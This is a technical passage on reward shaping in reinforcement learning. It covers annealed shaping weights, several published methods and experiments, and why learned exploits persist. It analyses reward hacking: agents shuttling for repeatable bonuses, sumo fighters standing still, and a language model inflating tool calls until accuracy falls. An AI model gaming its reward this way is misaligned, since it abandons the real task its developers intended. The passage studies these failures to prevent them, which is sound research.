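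Exploration also has to last long enough. Suppose an agent in the corridor has learned to shuttle without ever reaching G, and it picks a random direction with probability ε. To reach G from M, it must make two moves in a row against its learned policy. With ε = 0.1 this happens about once in 400 visits to M, and with ε = 0.01 about once in 40,000. If the designer reduces ε on the same schedule as w, the agent explores least just when the base reward begins to favour a different policy.

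### Too early, too late and not quite zero

If the shaping weight falls before the agent can reach the base reward reliably, the agent has little left to learn from. In DoorKey-8×8, an agent that has learned to pick up the key but not to open the door would then earn nothing for either. It would still have an advantage over an untrained agent, but further training without reward could gradually erase it. Bansal and colleagues could remove their extra reward early because it only had to teach movement, and their agents could learn the rest from the reward for winning matches.

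If the weight falls too late, the agent spends most of its training on the exploit. It then has few updates left to learn the task, and its policy may be much less random by then.

The bonus at M guides a new agent towards G but also rewards shuttling, so the designer has reason both to keep it and to remove it. A fixed schedule depends only on the number of updates, while the best time to remove the bonus depends on what the agent has learned, which varies between training runs. Making the bonus one-shot first removes most of the reason to anneal it quickly.

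A small nonzero shaping weight can still be exploitable, because the critical weight depends on the discount factor. In the corridor, the critical weight is 10(1 − γ²), which approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

| Discount factor | Critical weight | Is shuttling optimal at w = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.199 | no |
| 0.999 | 0.020 | no |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | yes |
| 1, with no time limit | 0 | yes |

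An exponential schedule that ends at 0.01 would therefore remove the exploit in the first two cases but not in the others. Only a weight of zero can be known to be safe without this calculation.

A tiny bonus can also have a large effect on learning. PPO compares each action's outcome with the critic's prediction, and most implementations rescale these differences to a standard size in every batch. If no episode in the batch reached G, the differences come entirely from the shaping term. A weight of 0.001 then changes the policy about as much as a weight of 1, provided the critic's predictions have adjusted to the current weight. The tiny re-entry bonus in Malegaonkar and colleagues' invisible-path experiment cut success sharply.

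### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Much of this bookkeeping is necessary because the shaping term is part of the reward. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) leave the term out of the reward in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. They started from a flaw in dynamic potential-based advice, which Harutyunyan and three colleagues proposed in 2015. That method learns a value function from any advice a designer supplies and uses the function as a changing potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that this would leave the optimal policy unchanged if the potential started at zero.

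Behboudian and colleagues showed that the agent's action values are off by the current potential, not the initial one. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the error can change which action looks best. They tested the method in a four-cell grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back to the action values fixed this, but the agent then learned more slowly than an unshaped one, even when the advice was good.

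Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), learns action values Q from the base reward alone and separate values A from the advice. The agent then chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

where the advice weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. (The paper writes the formula with a minus sign because it learns from the negative of the advice.) The agent's final choices depend only on Q, which never contained the advice, so there are no shaped values to unlearn.

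In the four-cell grid, PIES found the optimal policy despite the bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than an unshaped agent on a 20 × 20 grid and on cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. But the researchers chose the decay speed to suit the quality of the advice. In the four-cell grid, C = 5 worked best for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the speed this way in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise criticizes the fixed schedule because it can waste experience on bad advice and abandon good advice too soon.

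The method also needs a second value function, and the advice still influences which experiences the agent collects. If the advice keeps an agent shuttling between A and M from the first episode, Q contains only zeros when ξ reaches zero. The agent is therefore guaranteed to learn an optimal policy only if it keeps exploring after that point.

### Learning the weight from the base return

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, replace the schedule with a weight that the program learns. The agent trains on

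r(s, a) + z(s, a)F(s, a)

where z can give each state and action a different weight, including a negative one. The problem has two levels. The policy maximises this shaped reward, while the program adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns as much base reward as possible.

To adjust z, the program must estimate how a change in the weights would change the policy. The researchers tried three approximations. Explicit mapping gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so the program can measure the policy's response directly. Meta-gradient learning traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update. Incremental meta-gradient learning also carries forward their effects through earlier updates, so it must track how every policy parameter depends on every weight parameter.

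They tested all three on cart-pole, where 200 steps is the maximum. With two possible actions, plain PPO reached about 170 steps, and agents with a helpful shaping term came close to 200. The learned weights stayed positive. The researchers then reversed the shaping term, so that it penalised the agent for bringing the pole closer to upright. With continuous actions, agents that used the term at full weight did poorly throughout, while both meta-gradient methods reached about 180 steps and explicit mapping about 130. The learned weights had become negative, which turned the penalty back into a reward. Each result is an average over 20 training runs.

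Because each of these shaping terms was either helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single learned weight was enough, and it learned faster than weights that varied by state. It did less well when the term was helpful on one side of the pole and harmful on the other. The corridor resembles this mixed case, since the first entry into M is useful and later entries are not. But without the visited flag, even a weight that varies by state and action can't be different for first and later entries.

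The program also needs some base reward to learn from. If the agent never reaches G, its base return is zero whatever it does, so the program has no signal for adjusting the weights. When base reward is available, the main drawback is the extra computation needed to optimise the weights as well as the policy.

### Constraining the base return

Two related methods adjust the balance of rewards by comparing the agent with a second policy. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, developed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) for exploration bonuses. Let V(π) be a policy's base return and C(π) its shaping return, as before. EIPO looks for the policy that

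maximises V(π) + C(π), subject to V(π) = V(π*)

where π* is the best policy for the base reward alone. In other words, the agent may seek bonuses only in ways that cost it no base return.

Since nobody knows V(π*) in advance, EIPO trains a second policy on the base reward and uses it as the reference. The main agent trains on (1 + α)r + F, which has the same optimal policies as r + F/(1 + α), so the shaping weight is 1/(1 + α). EIPO raises α when the main agent earns less base reward than the reference and lowers α when it earns more. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from the other's.

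Suppose the reference policy has learned to reach G in the corridor while the main agent shuttles. The program keeps raising α. Once α passes about 4, the shaping weight is below 0.2 and shuttling is no longer optimal. If neither policy has reached G, both earn zero and α does not change.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND bonuses on 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs per game. EIPO's probability of beating PPO trained on the base reward alone was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for RND at a fixed weight. Its probability of beating RND with a linearly decaying bonus was 0.59. In most games α rose over time, so the learned schedule resembled annealing. In a few games α fell, including Carnival, where the agent's score jumped late in training as the bonus regained weight, which could not have happened under a schedule that only lowers the bonus's weight.

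EIPO's advantage was less clear in the games where exploration matters most. Its average score there was higher than the decaying bonus's, but the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. Its results were also less consistently good with ICM bonuses than with RND bonuses, which suggests that the starting value and step size of α may need tuning for each kind of bonus.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, changed the reference policy. In many robot tasks, agents trained on the base reward alone learn so little that matching them is no achievement. Heuristic Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO) instead

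maximises V(π) + C(π), subject to V(π) ≥ V(π_F)

where π_F is a policy trained only on the shaping reward. Both policies collect half of the experience in each round and learn from all of it. The program adjusts α as in EIPO, but without EIPO's rule for switching between policies.

On 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered shaping rewards, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating the policy trained on those rewards alone. Neither EIPO nor a fixed mixture of base and shaping rewards outperformed that policy overall. The researchers also asked twelve graduate students to write shaping rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. On a scale where the benchmark's own shaping reward scores 1, HEPO averaged 0.94 over the middle half of its runs, against 0.44 for PPO trained only on the students' rewards. HEPO did significantly better with nine of the twelve reward functions. Two students had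 reversed a sign and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. These mistakes are realistic, though all twelve reward functions were for the same task.

HEPO's constraint would not remove the exploit from the corridor. A policy trained only on the bonus shuttles forever and earns no base return, so the constraint requires only a base return of at least zero, which shuttling satisfies. An agent that went to G would exceed that minimum, so HEPO would lower α, and shuttling would become optimal again once α fell below about 4. HEPO therefore suits shaping rewards that already produce reasonable behaviour, while EIPO suits tasks where an agent can make progress on the base reward alone.

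Both methods train two policies, and Lee and colleagues expect the extra memory to discourage people from using HEPO on large language models. They also state that HEPO is not guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy.

### Weights that respond to skill or evidence

Other recent methods adjust shaping according to what the agent can do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2025 teacher–student system by Wang and others in which the teacher changes the weights of several extra rewards as the student's abilities develop. The system outperformed hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a real vehicle. In a 2024 method by Ma and others, a second learning agent generates the shaping reward and learns to maximize the first agent's base return.

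Shaping can also change as evidence accumulates. In 2018, Marom and Rosman proposed a method that starts with the designer's beliefs about rewards and gives them less influence as the agent gathers experience. Under suitable conditions, Q-learning still converges to the optimal policy for the original task. In 2025, Ma and others proposed a shaping reward based on estimated success rates, which are drawn at random from a range that narrows with experience. The shaping reward therefore varies widely at first and less later, but the method does not require it to fall to zero.

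No method in the survey both adjusts an added shaping term according to measured performance and guarantees that the optimal policy stays exactly the same. The two aims are compatible in theory, because a program could choose each new weight from the agent's results and apply it through the paired potential formula. The designer would still need a useful potential.

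## Experiments comparing constant and decaying shaping

The case for annealing rests on the claim that an agent will end up worse at the task if it receives an exploitable shaping term at full weight throughout training than if it receives the term only at first. A complete test would train otherwise identical agents with no shaping, constant shaping and decaying shaping, several times each. Few studies do all of this. Their results mostly favour decay, but constant shaping or no shaping sometimes performed equally well.

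### Sumo and penalty kicks

Bansal and colleagues made an early comparison of constant and decaying shaping, using the simulated fighters that learned to move before they learned to win. In sumo, two agents on a round platform try to knock each other down or push each other out. The winner receives 1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both receive −1,000 for a draw. In the penalty contest, one humanoid kicks a ball at a goal that another defends, and the rewards for winning and losing are again 1,000 and −1,000. A successful defender receives another 500 if it touched the ball and 500 more if it is still standing.

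The shaping term, which the researchers call a dense reward, gives a sumo humanoid 5 for each step it stays upright and subtracts its distance from the centre and small penalties for effort and impacts. The kicker's version rewards forward speed and standing, and subtracts the kicker's distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal.

One group of agents trained with this dense reward annealed to zero, over 500 updates in sumo and 1,000 in the penalty contest. Another group received the full dense reward plus the reward for winning throughout training. At various points in training, the researchers played the groups against each other for 800 games and measured win rates. The annealed agents won by a clear margin in sumo, and they won the penalty contest both as kickers and as defenders.

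The losing agents had learned to collect the dense reward. In sumo they stood up and moved to the centre of the platform. The defender stayed on its feet but did not learn to defend. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and an annealed defender stopped it easily. Carrying the ball probably earned more reward, because a kick sends the ball away from the kicker and immediately reduces its dense reward.

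Under the sumo reward, standing still can compete with winning. The discount factor was 0.995, so receiving 5 at every step forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1,000, as much as an immediate win. Suppose a match lasts at most 500 steps and a fight ends it at step 100. Without the smaller terms, the returns are as follows.

| Outcome | Result only | Result plus constant dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Win at step 100 | 606 | 1,000 |
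| Loss at step 100 | −606 | −212 |
| Fight with an even chance of winning | 0 | 394 |
| Both agents stand until a draw at step 500 | −82 | 837 |

If only the result counts, an agent should fight when its chance of winning is above about 43%. With the dense reward, it should fight only when that chance is above about 87%, and two opponents cannot both have such a high chance.

The dense reward also affected how strong the agents' training opponents were. Each agent trained against older versions of agents with the same reward scheme, so a kicker with constant shaping never faced a defender that had learned to defend. Some of the gap in win rates may therefore come from weaker training opponents. The annealed agents also combined the rewards using the mixing form, while the others used a plain sum. This probably mattered less, because the annealed agents were rewarded only for wins and losses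 during most of their training.

With 800 games, the standard error of a win rate is less than two percentage points, but this reflects only chance variation between games. The researchers do not report how many times they trained each kind of agent for this comparison, and they note that different random seeds often led to different behaviour. They also found that agents could not learn the contests without dense reward, but they give no scores for those agents.

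The dense reward lasted for only 10–15% of a typical training run, so the annealed agents were probably still learning basic movement when it faded. The experiment is good evidence that a short period of shaping can prevent this exploit, but it does not test whether annealing can remove the exploit after agents have learned it.

Huang and colleagues later used the same mixture of rewards for their evolving animals, but annealed it for every agent, so they did not compare annealing with constant shaping. They did find that early shaping could help prevent an unwanted strategy. Without about 100 rounds of practice at moving, simulated spiders in a race could learn to avoid physical contact by jumping over their opponents.

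### Rewarding a language model for calling tools

Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, describe SPEAR, whose capped tool-call bonus came up earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, to solve competition mathematics problems with a tool that runs code. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, with another 0.1 for correct formatting. The shaping term was

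μ × min(1, 0.1 × number of valid tool calls)

where the weight μ followed the cosine schedule from 1 to 0 over the first 200 updates. Training lasted 300 updates, so the model trained without the tool-call reward for the last 100.

The researchers compared this schedule with a constant weight and with no tool-call reward:

- With no tool-call reward, the model soon gave up on the tool. Its early code often failed because of missing imports or undefined variables, and it went back to reasoning in text alone.
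- With a constant weight, it learned to use the tool but then made more and more calls. These filled its limited response length before it could give a final answer, and its accuracy fell.
- With a decaying weight, it learned to use the tool and avoided the later fall in accuracy.

This is closer to the ideal experiment than the sumo contest, because the model, the problems and the kind of bonus stayed the same. But the researchers show the result only as training curves for one model, and do not report how many runs the curves represent.

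A cap on the bonus does not remove the exploit. A correct answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one, and each extra call adds 0.1 at full weight, so five extra calls offset a drop of 25 percentage points in the chance of answering correctly. The bound for one-shot bonuses implies that an optimal model could give up as much as 50 points of accuracy for a total bonus of 1, or 25 points if the weight is halved. The model had only eight turns in the setting with the shorter response limit, so a cap at ten calls could never take effect there.

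The treatment of overlong responses may also have contributed. Qin and colleagues normally leave responses that exceed the length limit out of the training update. If they did so here, the model received no penalty for exceeding the limit, while a response just under it could earn the full bonus.

SPEAR's ablations instead test the effect of adding the decaying tool-call reward to self-imitation, in which the model trains again on its own successful attempts. The researchers first added self-imitation to a strong baseline, then added the reward. They measured accuracy on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, using two 32-billion-parameter models and two response limits.

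The tool-call reward raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by between 0.5 and 5.0 percentage points. The largest gain was from 66.0% to 71.0%, for Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 problems with the longer limit. On the 2025 problems, the same model's accuracy rose only from 60.5% to 61.0%. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points, although each score averages 30 attempts. Self-imitation alone slightly lowered accuracy on the 2024 problems in all four settings, so accuracy on those problems improved only with the tool-call reward.

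The tool-call reward had more varied effects on household tasks described in text and on a simulated online shop. The next table shows success rates in percent for smaller models, all trained with self-imitation. GRPO is a training algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task instead of using a critic. GiGPO also compares individual steps.

| Model and algorithm | Household, no tool-call reward | Household, decaying reward | Shop, no tool-call reward | Shop, decaying reward |
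|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.3 | 88.9 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GiGPO | 90.6 | 91.2 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 90.6 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 93.6 | 94.1 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

In two of the eight comparisons, the model did better without the tool-call reward. One of these results may be a copying error, because the larger model with GRPO and the smaller model with GiGPO both have a score of 90.6 and identical scores on all six types of household task. The other result, a fall from 87.5% without the reward to 83.8% with it in the shop, has no such explanation.

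None of these ablations includes a constant tool-call reward, so they show the effect of adding a decaying reward but can't isolate the effect of the decay. They also don't measure how much results varied between training runs. Repeating the runs would take a lot of compute, since training a 32-billion-parameter model took about a week on 128 GPUs.

SPEAR avoids some of the technical problems of annealing. It uses GRPO, which has no critic whose estimates could lag behind changes in the weight. Self-imitation stores old rewards, but the program refills its store every two or three updates. With a 200-update cosine schedule, the weight in a stored reward is therefore out of date by at most about 0.02.

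The researchers recommend a decay of 100 to 200 updates, longer for a tool that is hard to master and close to zero for a model that already uses its tools well. They also suggest first trying a decay that lasts all of training, which seems to conflict with their warning that a long decay interferes with the reward for correct answers.

Models may keep calling tools after the reward for doing so stops. On questions that required searching an encyclopedia, the trained models made about 14 calls per question, although the reward covered only ten. The researchers attribute the extra calls to the early encouragement to explore. But many of these questions need several searches, and the researchers report no count for a model trained without the tool-call reward.

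### Milestones for phone-operating agents

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which decay made no useful difference. Its method, ADMIRE, trains vision-language models to operate Android apps from screenshots. The researchers trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 apps, and also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, which has 92 simpler tasks not used for training.

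ADMIRE takes its milestones from the agent's own successes. When the agent first completes a task, another language model lists the essential steps, such as opening a search box. It revises the list if the agent later finds a better route. During an attempt, a pointer marks the next unpaid milestone. At each step, the program compares a description of the agent's action with that milestone, and if the two texts are similar enough, it records a hit and moves the pointer on. (The published pseudocode leaves the pointer on the last milestone after a hit, so as written, an agent could be paid for that one repeatedly.)

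The reward then depends on whether the attempt succeeded. In a successful attempt, only the steps that hit a milestone receive shaping reward, equal to their similarity score, which is at most 1. In a failed attempt, every step receives k/K, where K is the number of milestones and k is the number the agent has reached, and steps that hit a milestone also receive half their similarity score. The reasoning is that success already provides a clear signal, whereas the agent would otherwise learn nothing from a failed attempt about how close it came to succeeding.

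The program multiplies all of this by a weight of 0.3 × 0.99ᵉ, where e is the number of epochs, or rounds of training, so far. The weight halves about every 69 epochs and is 0.04 after 200, but it never reaches zero.

Rewarding a failed attempt at every step could encourage an agent to wait, but two features of ADMIRE prevent this. An attempt ends after 20 steps, and the training algorithm scores each step by its own reward relative to the average, without adding up future rewards. Without these features, an agent could gain more by waiting than by finishing. Suppose the corridor's milestones are M and G, and an agent walks to M and stops. At the starting weight, it receives 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15 per step, which is worth 15 if it waits forever, compared with 9.9 for going on to G.

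Each step's own reward also includes the outcome of the whole attempt, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A correctly formatted step in a successful attempt therefore scores at least 1. If each milestone counts only once, a step in a failed attempt scores at most 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45, even before the weight decays.

To measure the effect of decay, the researchers held the weight at 0.3 throughout training. Success on MobileMiniWob++ was 62.0%, versus 61.1% with decay, a difference of about one task in 92. Success on AndroidWorld did not fall either. Removing the progress reward k/K from failed attempts lowered performance the most, and giving the same reward to successful attempts also had a larger effect than removing decay, again lowering performance.

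A 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.0% on AndroidWorld when trained with the full method and 39.7% when trained on the outcome alone. On MobileMiniWob++, the scores were 61.1% and 51.1%. Decay added no measurable improvement, so the gain seems to come from the milestones and from how the method divides the reward between successful and failed attempts. As in the other two studies, the researchers do not report how many training runs the comparison is based on.

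Zheng and colleagues suggest that decay was unnecessary because the milestones adapted to the agent's behaviour and so remained useful. This is plausible, but when decay was used, fixed milestones written by people worked almost as well as adaptive ones. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% across the two benchmarks with fixed milestones and 52.6% with adaptive ones. To test the explanation, they would also have had to remove the decay from the fixed milestones.

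The size of the reward may be a better explanation. At a weight above about 0.67, a step in a failed attempt could score more than 1 and so outrank an ordinary step in a successful one. AndroidWorld success stayed high at starting weights from 0.3 to 0.75 and fell at 0.9, which roughly fits this calculation. The progress reward also fades even without a schedule, because only failed attempts receive it and they become rarer as the agent improves.

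### Comparisons that include no shaping

In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) also annealed their shaping. They trained a language model to keep a short running summary of a long document or conversation, and a second model used the summary to complete a task. Because the task reward came late and rarely, they added a shaping term that rewarded information in the summary that helped predict the right answers. That term alone could teach the model to invent plausible text, so they added another that rewarded staying close to what the model had just read. They gradually reduced the shaping weight so that late training concentrated on the task itself. Their method did better than reinforcement learning baselines, but the comparison tests the shaping terms and the schedule together, so it does not isolate the effect of decay.

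Training on the outcome alone can nearly match training with a decaying reward. On three types of video-editing task in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), outcome-only training scored 0.559 and the decaying reward scored 0.568.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) found that constant shaping did little good and possibly some harm. The researchers trained versions of a language model to gain administrator access on Linux test machines. Every version started from the same model, which already succeeded 76% of the time, and trained for 1,000 steps. The reward was for success alone, or for success plus a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, a cost term, or both. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested each version on 100 new runs.

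At their best checkpoints, all four versions succeeded in 87–90% of runs within 20 rounds, and the version rewarded only for success reached 88%. By the end of training, adding the round bonus to the reward for success had lowered the success rate from 83% to 75%, and adding it to the version with the cost term had lowered the rate from 87% to 79%. With 100 runs per test, either gap could be due to chance, but an eight-point gap appeared in both comparisons. The researchers suspect that the agents with the bonus had begun to optimise the number of rounds at the expense of success. They observed that these agents often tried familiar attacks before they had evidence that the attacks would work.

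In this experiment, which used no annealing, choosing an earlier checkpoint had a similar effect because it limited how long the agent trained on the bonus. An engineer can do this without a decay schedule, provided the tests measure performance on the task itself and not the shaped reward. Picking the best of ten checkpoints slightly inflates its score, so the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test.

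## Why a learned exploit can outlast the reward that taught it

Once the shaping weight reaches zero, the agent is learning the original task. The task's reward and rules don't depend on past bonuses, so the agent's old estimates and habits are just an unusual starting point. Tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every action in every state, converges to the correct values from any starting point. By this argument, an exploit can't survive indefinitely after its reward is gone.

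The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate α shrinks at a suitable speed. The learning rate is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence that each update closes. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, have a similar guarantee. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a policy stored as a table and updated with exact gradients, the shortfall in return after t updates is at most a constant divided by t. The proof assumes that training episodes can start in any state.

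Practical systems break most of these conditions. Engineers usually reduce exploration as training goes on. They use neural networks instead of tables, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. They estimate gradients from samples, and they stop training after a fixed budget. Even if the other conditions held, training could end before the agent recovered, because a long-run guarantee doesn't bound the number of steps recovery takes.

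### How long the old values last

Suppose the designer of the corridor removes the repeatable bonus at M all at once. The agent values stepping back from M at 49.7, and it correctly values going on to G at 9.9. Moving from A to M now earns nothing, so the agent's new estimate for that move is 0.99 times its estimate for M. But its estimate for M comes from stepping back to A, which it values at 0.99 times its estimate for A. The loop's value is therefore estimated from itself. If each update replaces the old estimate completely (α = 1), one trip around the loop multiplies the value by 0.99² = 0.9801. After n trips it is

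49.75 × 0.9801ⁿ

which falls below 9.9 after about 81 trips. The agent makes all of these trips without receiving any reward. Each zero shows only that one move earned nothing, and the agent still expects later moves to pay.

A smaller learning rate or a higher discount factor makes the exploit last much longer.

| Discount factor | Learning rate | Trips before the agent goes to G |
|---|---|---|
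| 0.99 | 1 | about 81 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | about 1,500 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | about 16,000 |
| 0.999 | 1 | about 2,000 |

Cutting the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 makes recovery take nearly twenty times as long. At a rate of 1, each trip applies the discount twice in a row and lowers the estimates by 2%. At a rate of 0.1, each estimate moves only a tenth of the way towards 99% of the other, so it falls by about 0.1% per trip.

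Recovery is far slower with some learning rates that satisfy the convergence theorem, including the textbook choice of α = 1/n on the nth visit. With this rate, an agent that has already made many trips when the bonus disappears would have to multiply its total number of trips by about 10⁷⁰ before it preferred G. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that this rule can need time exponential in 1/(1 − γ), while rates that shrink more slowly, such as 1/n^0.6, need only polynomial time. With 1/n^0.6, an agent that had made 1,000 trips would need about 57,000 more. A constant learning rate breaks the theorem's conditions but lets this agent recover sooner.

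These figures assume that the agent already has an accurate estimate of G's value. If it has never reached G and its estimate for continuing towards G is zero, the loop's estimate shrinks towards zero but stays above it, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate never leaves the loop. An agent that has tried stepping back from N would also need more than 81 trips. That move used to earn the bonus too, so the agent has a second overvalued loop to unlearn.

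The agent recovers faster when each update uses more steps of actual reward. If it adds up 20 steps of reward before relying on an old estimate, each full update multiplies the loop's value by 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so nine updates are enough.

With gradual annealing, the agent recovers partly or fully before the bonus disappears. Suppose the bonus's weight falls linearly to zero over 1,000 trips. With full updates, the agent's estimate lags the falling reward by about 50 trips, and the agent switches to G after about 850 trips, so no exploit remains when the weight reaches zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is still about 31 at that point, and the agent shuttles for roughly another 1,100 trips. In both cases, the agent makes more useless trips in total than if the designer had removed the bonus at once. If an agent has already learned the exploit and no longer needs the bonus for guidance,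 annealing only delays its recovery.

### When the agent almost never tries the right action

Policy-gradient agents can be slow to recover even if their value estimates are correct. Most of them choose between discrete actions with a softmax policy, which stores a score θ for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to e^θ. Consider only the choice at M, and let p be the probability of going on towards G. If z is the score for going on minus the score for stepping back, then

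p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Let Δ be the amount by which going on is better than stepping back, and treat it as fixed. The expected return is a constant plus pΔ. Its slope is p(1 − p)Δ with respect to one score and minus that with respect to the other, so an update with step size η raises z by 2ηΔp(1 − p). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Treating updates as continuous gives

dp/dt = 2ηΔp²(1 − p)²

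Integrating from a starting probability p₀ up to 1/2 gives the number of updates until the agent is as likely to go on as to turn back:

t = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2ηΔ)

When p₀ is small, the term 1/p₀ is much larger than the rest. With Δ = 1 and η = 0.1, recovery takes about 540 updates from p₀ = 0.01 and about 50,000 from p₀ = 0.0001. An engineer watching the agent would see almost no difference between the two policies, since both step back at least 99% of the time, but the second takes more than 90 times as long to correct.

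The rate depends on p² because a small p slows learning in two ways. The agent rarely tries the right action, so that action contributes little to the gradient, and a given change in the action's score hardly changes its probability.

The same equation describes how the agent learned the exploit. If stepping back was better by Δ′ while the bonus lasted, then after T updates 1/p is about 2ηΔ′T, so recovery takes about TΔ′/Δ updates. In the corridor, shuttling was worth about 40 more than going to G when the bonus was present and is worth about 10 less without it, so each update spent on the exploit takes about four to undo. This estimate is rough because the gap would change as the agent's policy did, but it shows why catching an exploit early matters.

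Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, proved that this kind of delay is unavoidable for ordinary softmax policy gradients with learning rates of at most 1. Even in a problem with a single state and exact gradients, escape from some starting policies takes at least C/(Δp) updates, where C is a positive constant. In their simulations, the escape time also grew in proportion to 1/p as p became small.

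One of their experiments resembles the corridor. An agent in a four-room grid could reach one goal worth 1.0 or four sub-goals worth 0.7 each, and it could collect any of these rewards repeatedly by stepping away and back. The softmax agent easily got stuck at the sub-goals, even with exact gradients. An agent that turned scores into probabilities with powers instead of exponentials quickly reached the best goal. With powers, learning depends less on p, so the agent learns rare actions faster.

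With more than two actions, an agent can leave one bad action and get stuck on another. In their paper on convergence rates, Mei and colleagues gave an agent three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In both runs, it started with 94% of its probability on the worst action. When the best action started with 5% and the middle one with 1%, the agent was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, it first moved to the middle action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

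Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why actions worse than the one an agent currently favours make it harder for the agent to switch to the best action. These worse actions lower the average return, which makes the favoured action look better than average. Because the agent chooses the favoured action so often, its score can then rise faster than the best action's. Their modified gradient gives less weight to actions that turn out worse than average, especially rare ones, and it escapes much faster from the same bad start. The proofs cover tabular policies, and the paper gives an example in which the method fails when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In a test with a neural network on images of digits, the method still recovered from bad starting policies faster than the standard gradient.

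Convergence can be even slower on longer tasks. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks where the number of updates needed grows at least exponentially as the discount factor approaches 1, even from a reasonable starting policy. These tasks are a worst case, but they show that the theorem from 2020 does not guarantee convergence within any particular number of updates.

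The closest experiment to withdrawing a bonus changes the task after an agent has learned it. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) trained agents on Mountain Car for 100,000 steps, then swapped the left and right actions and trained for another 100,000. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the standard method never recovered. A modified method that had done about equally well before the swap did recover. Both results are averages over 50 runs.

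The two methods respond differently when returns fall below the critic's prediction. After the swap, the critic still predicted the old return, so the actual return was much lower than predicted. The standard update multiplies this difference by one minus the probability of the chosen action, which is close to zero when the agent is nearly certain. The modified update omits this factor, so the shortfall makes the policy more random and the agent starts to explore. An agent that has just lost its bonus is in a similar position, because its critic still predicts 49.7 from a loop that now earns nothing.

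### Poor data and networks that learn less well

A shuttling agent also collects little of the experience it needs. As calculated earlier, an agent in the corridor that picks a random direction on 1% of its moves gets from M to G only about once in 40,000 visits. Recomputing the stored rewards without the bonus corrects the loop's value but adds no experience near the goal. PPO's fresh batches can be even less informative. If the agent continues past M with probability 0.0001, about nine in ten batches of 2,048 moves include no example of this.

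This imbalance also weakens the formal guarantee for Q-learning. Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, gives a bound for the 1/n learning rate in which the error shrinks as

1/t^(R(1 − γ))

when γ is close to 1. Here R is the frequency of the least-tried combination of state and action divided by that of the most-tried one. In the corridor, an agent that shuttles and picks a random direction 10% of the time has an R of about 1/400. Uniform experience would give R = 1, so the exploit makes an already tiny exponent hundreds of times smaller.

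Even good data may not help a network that has trained too heavily on its early experience. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used SAC, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. One agent updated its networks 100,000 times on its first 100 data points and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

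A second experiment tested whether the network or its data caused the poor performance. The researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly, and then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with fresh networks. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the failing agent had collected useful data but could not learn from it.

These agents had the same reward throughout, so the experiments show that early training can leave lasting damage, but they don't show that exploits cause it. The heavy priming was also deliberately extreme. But many shaping terms have their greatest influence early in training, when a network is most vulnerable to this bias.

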